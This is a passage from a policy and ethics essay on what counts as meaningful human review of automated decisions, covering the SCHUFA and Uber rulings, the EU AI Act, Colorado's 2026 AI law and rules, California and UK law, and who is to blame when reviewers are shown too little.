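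Sometimes one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held (C-634/21) that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The woman who brought the case had been refused a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

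The Court was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant would have to ask the lender about a calculation it had not made and usually could not explain. The agency, which could explain it, would owe her nothing under Article 22. The judgment closes this gap. It also means that having a loan officer at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the score outside the Article. But the Court didn't say how to measure "draws strongly". If a lender's staff follow the score 95 per cent of the time, they may be deferring to it, or they may be reading the same bank statements and reaching the same conclusion.

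Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The new wording would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it keeps the word "solely", so the dispute over what counts as a person's involvement would continue.

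### What Uber could not show

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as human review in cases that drivers had brought against two taxi apps, Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that staff on a specialist team had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, on the basis that two members of the team had to agree before closing an account.

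The Court of Appeal did not accept this, finding that human involvement in the decisions was not much more than a "purely symbolic act". Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side first. In the Ola case, the court classed some of the company's deductions from drivers' earnings as solely automated decisions.

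These rulings put the burden of proof on the company, which, unlike a driver, can know what a fraud analyst in another country had on screen. They also show that describing a review process proves little. The two-person rule satisfied one court but not the other, and neither court had a record of what the two people had looked at. Such a record might have saved Uber's case, or it might have weakened it by showing that the two people approved a fraud flag within seconds of each other.

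### Guidance on the interface

The Dutch data protection authority has since developed a practical tool for meaningful human intervention, on which it consulted in 2025. The tool consists largely of questions for organisations about the reviewer, the technology and its design, the working process and governance. The design questions cover whether reviewers can get at the relevant information and whether its presentation on screen steers them towards the algorithm's answer. The Home Office's IPIC tool would raise concerns about steering, because reviewers must write an explanation to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click.

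The 2025 EDPS paper also treats the interface as part of oversight. Reviewers need information they can understand and use, enough time, and a working way to intervene. Both documents reflect the evidence on reviewers' behaviour more closely than Article 22 does. But they are guidance, and an organisation that ignores them breaks the law only if a regulator or court concludes that the resulting review wasn't meaningful.

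### The AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act covers how AI systems are designed. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum. Three of its Articles concern the human reviewer.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Being aware of the bias may not prevent it, since wrong AI suggestions still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

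All of this concerns information about the system. Article 14 would help the caseworker understand what a 70 per cent score means and how often the tool is wrong, but it does not expressly require the packet to include the transcript.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they are under its control. A log kept for only six months might have been deleted before an outside reviewer looked at Nick van Terheyden's insurance claim.

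Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events that help to identify risks and monitor how it operates. An engineer could meet this duty without logging which panels a reviewer opened. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. Two people must normally verify such a match separately before anyone acts on it, which reduces the risk that one defers to the other.

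None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further than the EU in specifying what a reviewer must look at. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law on 14 May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It has large exemptions. Most of it does not apply to health insurers such as Cigna, except as employers.

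The Act covers a system only if its output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. A rejected job applicant has no way to prove either condition, because she doesn't know whether the hiring manager only glanced at her score or relied on it.

The rules that the Attorney General adopted in November 2026 deal with this through a presumption. According to Staney, who quotes the adopted text, an output counts as a material influence if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The deployer can then rebut the presumption with evidence. The kinds of evidence include the following:

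- the decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI output
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do this
- they had the authority and the subject-matter expertise for a review of their own
- the deployer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list. Staney also quotes a law firm's advice that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

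If the rebuttal succeeds, the tool was not a material influence, so the Act's duties don't apply to that decision. These include the duties to notify the rejected candidate and to let them ask for a review. A good review before the decision therefore replaces the right to one afterwards, which is reasonable if the earlier review really was independent.

The heart-sound experiment described earlier suggests that the evidence on this list won't always establish independence. The physicians who judged first had the evidence, time, expertise and authority for a strong rebuttal, yet many still changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one, so its influence on them was clearly material. A provisional decision that the manager recorded before opening the score would be better evidence. If the final decision is the same, the score probably didn't produce it.

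The last item on the list could also lead to worse decisions. If the AI recommended a candidate and the manager rejected her anyway, the recommendation didn't cause the rejection. But some employers may take the item to mean that enough overrides in other cases will protect them. They would then have a reason to encourage overrides for the record, and some of those would replace right answers with wrong ones.

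### The right to a review in Colorado

If the tool did materially influence an adverse decision, the affected person can ask for "meaningful human review". The Colorado General Assembly's definition requires a reviewer with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and the training to conduct the review. The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and material limitations, the categories of data used and the principal factors behind the output.

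This is the only definition in the comparison that names primary evidence, but the word "available" is its weak point. In the lease example, the letter that cleared the tenant never reached the reviewer's packet. The company could say that the letter wasn't available, and the tenant could answer that the company had it all along and only needed to ask a colleague.

The draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law proposed in August support the tenant. They require training that enables reviewers to judge whether looking at "additional available primary evidence" would be valuable, and such evidence must be outside the packet. But the record that the draft requires, as described earlier, lists the evidence available "to the reviewer". A deployer could read this as meaning only what was in the packet, and the record would then omit the missing letter.

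The August draft also adds conditions that the statute lacks. Where feasible, the reviewer must not have made the original decision or work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the deployer must protect reviewers from retaliation. Some of Poland's employment advisors had managers who prohibited overrides, so they would have failed this test however carefully they read each file.

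Under the draft, the reviewer also decides what kind of review could change the outcome. If the system lacked an important fact, as with the tenant, the reviewer should look at the evidence the person supplies. If the data were right but the system seems to have malfunctioned, the review may consist of fixing the system and running it again.

One of the draft's own examples shows the drawback of this flexibility. A shop's automated system refuses a customer a credit card, and she asks for a human review. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold. Under the draft, the reviewer does not have to examine the underlying evidence, because the system "functioned as expected". But a system can function as expected and still rely on a wrong credit score. The customer has a separate right to correct inaccurate data, which may solve the problem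 if she knows the score is wrong. Even so, it is odd that a review can count as meaningful when nobody looked at the evidence, which the statute expressly requires the reviewer to consider.

The right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the August draft, whether a review is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm to the person, whether the harm can be reversed, what checking the primary evidence would add, and the cost. The deployer has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable.

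According to Staney, the adopted rules give a deployer 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review. AI "may not assist" in the review.

### Tools that only summarise

Two exemptions in the Act are particularly relevant to what reviewers see. The first excludes from the definition of automated decision-making technology a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. The second covers using such technology to summarise, organise or present information for human review, provided the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or other inference that materially influences the decision. The Act also leaves out spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. If a Colorado employer built a tool like Chinook to process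 job applications, it would probably be exempt.

These exemptions are justified because, without them, the Act might cover every translation tool and document search, and an employer would have to send notices because a manager had used software to sort files by date. A person who reads a summary alongside the original documents may well make a better decision than one who tries to read everything.

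But a tool that only summarises can still determine the outcome. Suppose an employer records job interviews and has an AI write half a page on each. An applicant says, "I've never had the title of manager, but I ran the night shift for two years." The summary states that she has no management experience. The hiring manager reads only the summary and rejects her.

If the tool had also given the applicant a score of 41 out of 100, the presumption would apply as soon as the manager looked at it. The employer would then have to show what else the manager had examined, and the manager had examined nothing else. Without the score, the employer can argue that the tool only summarised information, so the applicant gets no notice and no right to a review. Yet the false sentence probably did more damage than the score would have, because it reads as plain fact.

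Her lawyer could argue that the tool made an inference about her, which the second exemption doesn't allow, because "no management experience" is not in the recording. The lawyer could also argue that the word "solely" in the first exemption excludes a tool that draws conclusions while it summarises, and that "administrative processing" means back-office work, not the choice of whom to hire. These arguments are decent but untested, and they work best against summaries that add something. If the summary had accurately reported that she had never been a manager but left out the night shift, it would be hard to find any inference in it.

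The exemption may also apply to the review of her application. The August draft bars "ADMT", the Act's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology, from assisting in a meaningful human review, but a tool that solely summarises is not ADMT under the Act. If the final rule has the same wording, a reviewer could reconsider the application using the same half-page summary that misled the manager. The requirement to consider primary evidence should keep the reviewer from relying on the summary alone, because the recording is plainly available. The reviewer could still read the summary first and listen to the recording with its conclusion in mind.

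The first exemption also covers tools that "route" information, which raises a similar problem. A routing tool determines which cases reach a person, and most of the uncaught errors may be in the cases that no person sees, as in the earlier queue calculation. In another example from the August draft, a system chooses 10 of 87 job applicants for interview. The draft rightly treats the other 77 as people with an adverse outcome, but an employer could describe the same software as a tool that routes promising applications to a manager.

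The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception. A system that would otherwise be high-risk may be exempt from the strictest duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a person's assessment, unless it profiles people. A better exemption in either place would depend on what the reviewer receives. A system that writes summaries could be exempt if the reviewer also gets the original, with a working reference from each statement in the summary to its source. An employer who gives managers only the summary would have to comply with the Act.

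### The objections from business

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to an October draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation. In that draft, the presumption applied when the decision-maker had reviewed an output about a person and made a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because by design it also covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. In Crenshaw's view, the rule thus "penalizes accuracy" and removes the reason to conduct a human review.

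The point about causation is correct, and the Dane County bail trial suggests how much it matters. Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, so its net effect accounted for about 7 per cent of the decisions that matched it. Most of the others would have matched anyway, so a similar rule applied there would presume influence in a great many cases where there was none.

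But the presumption only determines who has to bring evidence, and the employer has the evidence. An employer whose managers do read the work samples needs only to record that they did. The complaint about incentives is weaker still, because a review is the main way to rebut the presumption, provided it leaves a record.

In the passages of the adopted text that Staney quotes, the presumption no longer requires the decision to be consistent with the output. It is enough that the deployer reviewed the output, and a decision that departs from it is now evidence for the defence. If these passages contain the whole rule, the Chamber removed the wording it disliked but broadened the presumption.

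Crenshaw also argues that the rules on review after a decision are more prescriptive than the statute, but cites only the part of the statute's definition that requires a trained individual with the authority to override. The Colorado General Assembly also required the reviewer to consider primary evidence, to avoid defaulting to the output, and to understand how the system produced it. Spelling out those duties in detail does not by itself add to the statute.

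The Chamber also wants the Act to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as an income threshold, because they exercise no discretion. That is true, but it doesn't help someone whose income is wrong in the database. The October draft already let deployers rebut the presumption by pointing to hard cut-offs they apply consistently.

The rules do give business some of what it wanted. In its earlier *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for objective indicators that a person was meaningfully involved, such as the authority to consider additional factors and to reject a recommendation. The adopted list of rebuttal evidence roughly matches that request, but adds time and subject expertise.

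SIFMA, which represents American securities firms and banks, argued in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) that merely seeing an output, or agreeing with it, should not raise the presumption. It also wanted the rules to state that using software to pick out accounts or applications for human review does not materially influence the decision. How fair this is depends on what happens to the accounts or applications that aren't picked. If a bank's software picks out 50 suspicious payments and lets the others through, the other customers have no reason to complain, but if it picks out 50 promising loan applications and refuses the others, it has decided those refusals without human review.

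Another of SIFMA's requests would let companies refuse a human review of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job or credit card applications, provided that they disclose the criteria behind the refusal. SIFMA considers human review of lending decisions commercially unreasonable. A rough calculation makes this doubtful. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and 5 per cent ask for a review, the share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal. At half an hour each, those 500 reviews would take 250 hours, or less than seven weeks' work for one person. A lender that refuses millions of applicants would need a whole department for reviews, but it would also have more revenue to pay for one.

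SIFMA makes a stronger argument that a reviewer's competence and authority matter more than their place in the organisation, since a small firm may have only one person who understands the subject. Its request that existing business records satisfy the duty to document reviews is less persuasive, because ordinary logs often omit what the reviewer saw, as the lease example showed.

### The case for stricter rules

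The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, filed joint comments on the proposed rules with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in October. EPIC considers the rules a positive step but says some provisions let deployers evade their responsibilities. Its counsel Kara Williams told the public hearing that many of the draft rules would allow deployers to "continue to avoid responsibility".

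The Act gives this worry some support. A deployer can keep a decision outside the Act by rebutting the presumption, describing the tool as one that only summarises or routes, or relying on an exemption for its industry. Even if the Act applies, the deployer can argue that a review would not be commercially reasonable. In each case the deployer makes the first judgement, and the affected person may never learn about it. A candidate who receives no notice can't tell whether the employer used no AI, used it and has a good rebuttal, or didn't comply.

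A sensible remedy would be to make deployers write down the basis for a rebuttal or an exemption when they first rely on it, and keep it for as long as their other records. An honest employer would have to write a page or two for each tool, plus a line for each decision. An investigator could then check the stated basis against the interface record.

### Where enforcement stands

The rules may have little effect for some time. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, a deployer generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the Attorney General can bring a case, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Department of Law would need another 0.4 of a full-time post.

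Enforcement is also on hold. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier law that the Act replaced. Staney reports that a court order in that case bars the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge's decision. As of 3 December, Staney adds, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Crenshaw notes that the Attorney General's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

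The presumption will probably matter first to companies' lawyers, who must advise on what to record before anyone knows how strictly the state will apply it. The Act requires deployers to keep records for three years after a decision. A company that keeps no records in 2027 may have no evidence to offer in rebuttal if an investigator asks about that year's decisions in 2029.

### California and the UK

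California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. They apply only if a system replaces human decision-making "substantially", meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

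California's rules don't apply if the review meets all three conditions. They therefore wouldn't cover the Colorado hiring manager who reads work samples, holds interviews and looks at a score, whereas in Colorado the employer has to rebut a presumption. Unlike Colorado, California also exempts businesses below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

A doctor who approves fifty refusals with one click does not meet California's second condition, because the doctor has not analysed any of them. A manager who reads only an AI summary when the recording is available also fails it, having not reviewed "other relevant information". The condition's effect will depend largely on whether regulators ask companies to prove they meet it. A company that believes its reviewers meet the conditions has little reason to tell consumers that a system was involved. If the rules apply,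 the business must generally offer either a way to opt out of the automated system or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone assessing the involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

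A minister could use that power to specify that approving a recommendation without opening the file is not meaningful involvement, which would put pressure on tools like IPIC. The minister could instead specify that any approval by a trained official is enough. Because the government makes heavy use of such tools itself, Parliament has reason to look closely at any such regulations.

The UK has also changed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation can now make these solely automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the affected person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An organisation that says its reviewers were meaningfully involved avoids these duties, and the affected person can then lose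 the right to human review.

The table sets out what each regime requires the reviewer to see or consider, and what it requires someone to record.

| Regime | What the reviewer must see or consider | What must go on record |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing specified in the Article; all the relevant data, according to regulators' guidelines | No set record of each review, but a general duty to be able to show compliance |
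| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enough about the system to interpret, disregard or reverse its output | Automatic system logs, kept for at least six months; the identity of human verifiers only for remote biometric identification |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Substantial information other than the AI output | No set form, but the deployer needs evidence of the review, such as the time, authority and expertise behind it |
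| Colorado, review on request | Relevant, available primary evidence, plus the output's intended use, limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors | Records that show compliance, kept for three years; in the August draft, also the evidence available to the reviewer, the times, the result and written reasons |
| California | The output and any other relevant information | The human's role, described in the notice to consumers |
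| UK | Nothing specified, but the involvement must be "meaningful" | No set record of each review, but a general duty to be able to show compliance |

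## Who is responsible when the reviewer was shown too little?

The legal tests of human review mostly bind the deployer. They don't settle whether a reviewer who approved a wrong output deserves blame for it. In the lease example, the employee who approved the refusal, and whose name alone is on it, never received the letter that cleared the tenant of causing a water leak.

### Knowledge and control

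Philosophers usually hold that someone can be blamed for an action only if they acted freely enough (the control condition) and knew enough about what they were doing (the epistemic condition). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the epistemic condition may require awareness of the act itself, what makes it wrong, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both conditions to Aristotle and assumes that software can meet neither, so people must be responsible for what it does.

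The employee knew that they were refusing a lease and that losing a home is serious. They did not know that the tenant was innocent of the leak, so the epistemic condition seems to fail. Whether they had control is less clear. They could have pressed "Override", but little on the screen gave them a reason to, and there was no button for asking a question.

Ignorance isn't always an excuse, though, because people can be to blame for it. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John ignored a conspicuous sign above the button, most philosophers would not excuse him. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this kind of omission a "benighting act", because it leaves the person in the dark. The employee may have committed one too, by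 opening an entry marked "Referred for investigation" without asking how the investigation had ended.

### The duty to ask

The argument for blaming the reviewer is that a person who signs a decision vouches for it. If every gap in the packet were an excuse, reviewers would have no reason to look for gaps. In medicine, traditional legal doctrines place liability squarely on the clinician, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*.

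Detroit's police chief took a similar view after a false facial recognition match led police to arrest an innocent man. "It wasn't facial recognition that failed," the chief said. "What failed was a horrible investigation." The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

The duty to ask for missing information is easy to defend for detectives, because looking for further evidence is their job. A reviewer with 43 seconds for each case can't telephone another department about every line on the screen. The duty seems fair only if something suggests that information is missing and the reviewer has the time and a way to ask about it.

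Philosophers also disagree about whether people are to blame when it never occurs to them to ask. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists hold that we are culpable for our ignorance only if we were aware that we should inform ourselves better. Attributionists hold that we are culpable whenever our ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. If the employee thought "I ought to check that" but didn't bother because it was only a tenant, both camps would blame them. If the thought never crossed the employee's mind, a volitionist would excuse them unless they had knowingly neglected some earlier duty to learn. This has the awkward consequence that the least curious reviewers are the hardest to blame. An attributionist's judgment would depend on whether the employee didn't care what happened to tenants or had learned from hundreds of cases that the screen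 never shows results.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person in an automated system can bear the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in an automated system, the technology is protected and the person is harmed.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After the reactor shut down, cooling water drained through a valve that had jammed open. No gauge in the control room directly showed how much cooling water the steam generator tank held. The automatic controls had this measurement, but the operators had to work it out from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Less than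 two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission recommended more attention to the design of control rooms, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

The lease employee was in a similar position, because the company had the decisive fact but the screen did not show it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to current AI. When a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that could harm the patient, the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake gets the blame, and providers disclaim responsibility for the resulting harm.

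The operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident and made it worse, but Elish argues that they took more of the blame than their share of the control justified. Before we can call the employee a moral crumple zone, we have to establish how much control they had, and we can't determine that from the concept alone.

### Should the deployer have relied on a reviewer at all?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies that treat a human check as a safeguard. In Green's reading, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. An agency can advertise an algorithm as more accurate than people, then blame the person overseeing it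 when it errs.

Green considers Detroit's police chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, yet the department used it.

Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to have scores if judges may use them only when they change nothing. If the scores are meant to improve sentences, they must influence the judge, which makes the judge's discretion a weaker safeguard than the court supposed.

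Green would require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. The agency could use the system only after public review and approval. For example, a public housing agency might have to plant wrong recommendations among real ones and count how many its staff caught. If they caught few, the agency couldn't use the system, so no employee would be held responsible for approving its mistakes.

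Putting this burden on deployers is sensible, but Green's view of reviewers is somewhat too pessimistic. Call workers in Allegheny County often made good decisions despite wrong scores, and judges in Dane County seem to have been mostly right to resist harsh recommendations. In both places, people had information of their own. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, though probably not enough to remove the problem. The results of a test before launch also hold for only a limited time, because a display that helps new reviewers may make experienced ones less accurate.

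### Designing the reviewer's job

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers for inserting a person without saying what the person is for. The paper takes no side on whether people or algorithms should make decisions. It lists nine possible roles for the person, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing a process down and taking the blame. A "liability sponge", who is there to soak up blame, only has to be present, but a reviewer meant to correct errors must be able to change the result.

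Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer can fairly be responsible, provided the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The lease employee lacked the information. To prevent such cases, they want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system, as it already does in some dangerous industries. American rules for automatic train-stopping systems require designers to explain the system's actions to the operator and to put urgent information in the centre of view. Companies must also write down what they assume about human performance, so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience.

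A landlord could do the same by writing down its assumption, "Reviewers will ask about any violation that has no result", and then checking the event logs. If reviewers asked in only three cases out of a hundred, the assumption would be false, and the company would know this before another tenant lost a home. Crootof and colleagues concede that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify where failures don't kill people, but this exercise would cost very little.

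The power to decide may also affect whether reviewers feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one option felt significantly less responsible than the others, but they did not hold the developer more responsible.

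Two options were enough to restore the feeling, so a deployer could exploit this by adding a button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not count as oversight. An "Override" button comes close to a pseudo-choice if the screen gives reviewers no basis for using it.

### The vendor's share

In the lease example, the interface had no column for the result of an investigation. If the property company rented the software and couldn't add one, only the vendor could change that part of the display. The vendor may not have known that this landlord investigated violations. That would be a weaker excuse if the vendor had sold the product to landlords without asking how they handled disputes, and it would not be an excuse at all once a customer had complained about the missing column.

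The vendor could reply that the company chose the product, supplied the data and should have tested both. This is fair, but it shifts blame mainly to the company's managers and hardly at all to the employee. The vendor would be less to blame if the company could have added the column in its settings and never did.

According to Crootof and colleagues, American judges regularly place liability for accidents involving robots on the human in the loop. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reported that, as of 2020, courts seemed reluctant to hold developers of health-care AI liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful outcome, and another 41 per cent preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

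The rulings on Uber, Chinook and Cigna described earlier concern what an organisation did or whether a decision was lawful, so none of those courts had to decide whether an individual reviewer was to blame for missing something the screen left out. Medical malpractice suits come closer because they often concern one doctor's care, but most settle out of court and out of the public record, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have therefore studied the question with mock jurors.

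### What mock jurors think

In an experiment published in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered a radiologist more culpable if an AI had correctly found the abnormality. Bernstein said missing something the AI had found could be worse for the radiologist than making the same mistake without AI. Participants were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality. They were also more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates, according to Penn State. This is reasonable, since dismissing an alarm looks less careless if many of the system's alarms are false.

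In the same team's March 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with a brain bleed. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75 per cent of participants said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked both before and after.

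The radiologist made the same mistake about the same scan in both versions. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that reading the scan twice looks like careful judgement, while reading it once may look like deference to the AI. That explanation is slightly odd, because the radiologist had overruled the AI. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment caught no more of the AI's errors when they made their own judgement first, so jurors may be rewarding a precaution that does little for patients. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

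Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2021 American experiment and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts usually have the most influence on malpractice cases. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

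| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For each dose, all three groups rated the doctor higher when the AI had agreed, and four of the six differences are statistically significant. The effects are modest, but as in the radiology results, people were more sympathetic to a professional's error when the AI had agreed with it.

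Reviewers who know this have another reason to approve. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, said of radiologists, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Because of this caution, patients then undergo follow-up tests they don't need.

None of these experiments varied how much of the evidence the doctor could see, so they don't show how jurors would treat a reviewer whose screen left out the decisive fact.

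### Why a record can clear or convict

*Radiologist burnout* mentions that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A patient's lawyer can then show that the AI had marked the bleed. The same file could help the radiologist if it also contained a first reading made without the AI, or showed that the mark appeared only after the report was finished.

The lease record also contains evidence both for and against the employee. The frozen packet proves that they never had the letter, but also that "Referred for investigation" was in front of them when they approved the refusal. An investigator who already knows about the burst pipe will immediately see that those words mattered, but to the employee they may have been one line among hundreds that day.

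A company could correct for hindsight by showing the same screen to other reviewers who don't know the outcome and counting how many ask about the investigation. If most do, the employee was probably careless, but if hardly any do, the company should look for the problem in the screen first. The company can only run this test if it has a record of the display.

### Three versions of the refusal

In the original version, the packet did not include the letter, and on most of these views the employee deserves little blame. Even someone who believes in a strict duty to ask could fault the employee only for not asking about three words that came without a result. If the company disciplined the employee and changed nothing else, Elish's term would fit well. More responsibility lies with whoever specified that the nightly copy include violations without the findings, and with whoever designed a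 screen with no place for the findings.

The positions diverge if the letter was in the packet but behind a tab that the employee never opened. One click would have revealed it, so the failure to click looks like a benighting act. But a tab labelled "Investigation result: 1 new" is a much clearer warning than one labelled "Documents (43)". The employee was unusually careless if nine out of ten other reviewers open the tab. If only one in ten does, the company's review usually misses such letters, which should hardly surprise the company, since most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on a source link. Crootof and colleagues' condition about time also matters, because a manager who allows 43 seconds a case has largely decided that reviewers won't open tabs.

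Suppose the screen had shown "burst pipe, tenant not at fault" beside the leak, and the employee had approved the refusal anyway. With enough time and the authority to override, the employee would have had everything that Crootof and colleagues require, and "moral crumple zone" would be the wrong term. The employee might still not have taken the line in. Green would add that managers can predict that some reviewers will defer to the system. The managers are then also to blame, but that doesn't excuse the employee, because two people can both be fully at fault for the same refusal.

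### Where the positions still disagree

The dispute between volitionists and attributionists remains even after the investigator learns where the letter was. The record may show that the employee didn't open a tab, but not whether they felt they should have or whether they cared. Their colleagues' habits are only indirect evidence of either.

Green would still disagree with Crootof and colleagues about what to do next. Crootof and colleagues would have the company fix the data link and the screen and define the reviewer's job. Green would also want proof that the repaired review works, and would have the company stop using the system without it. One tenant's record isn't enough to settle the disagreement, which depends on how often reviewers catch errors across many cases.

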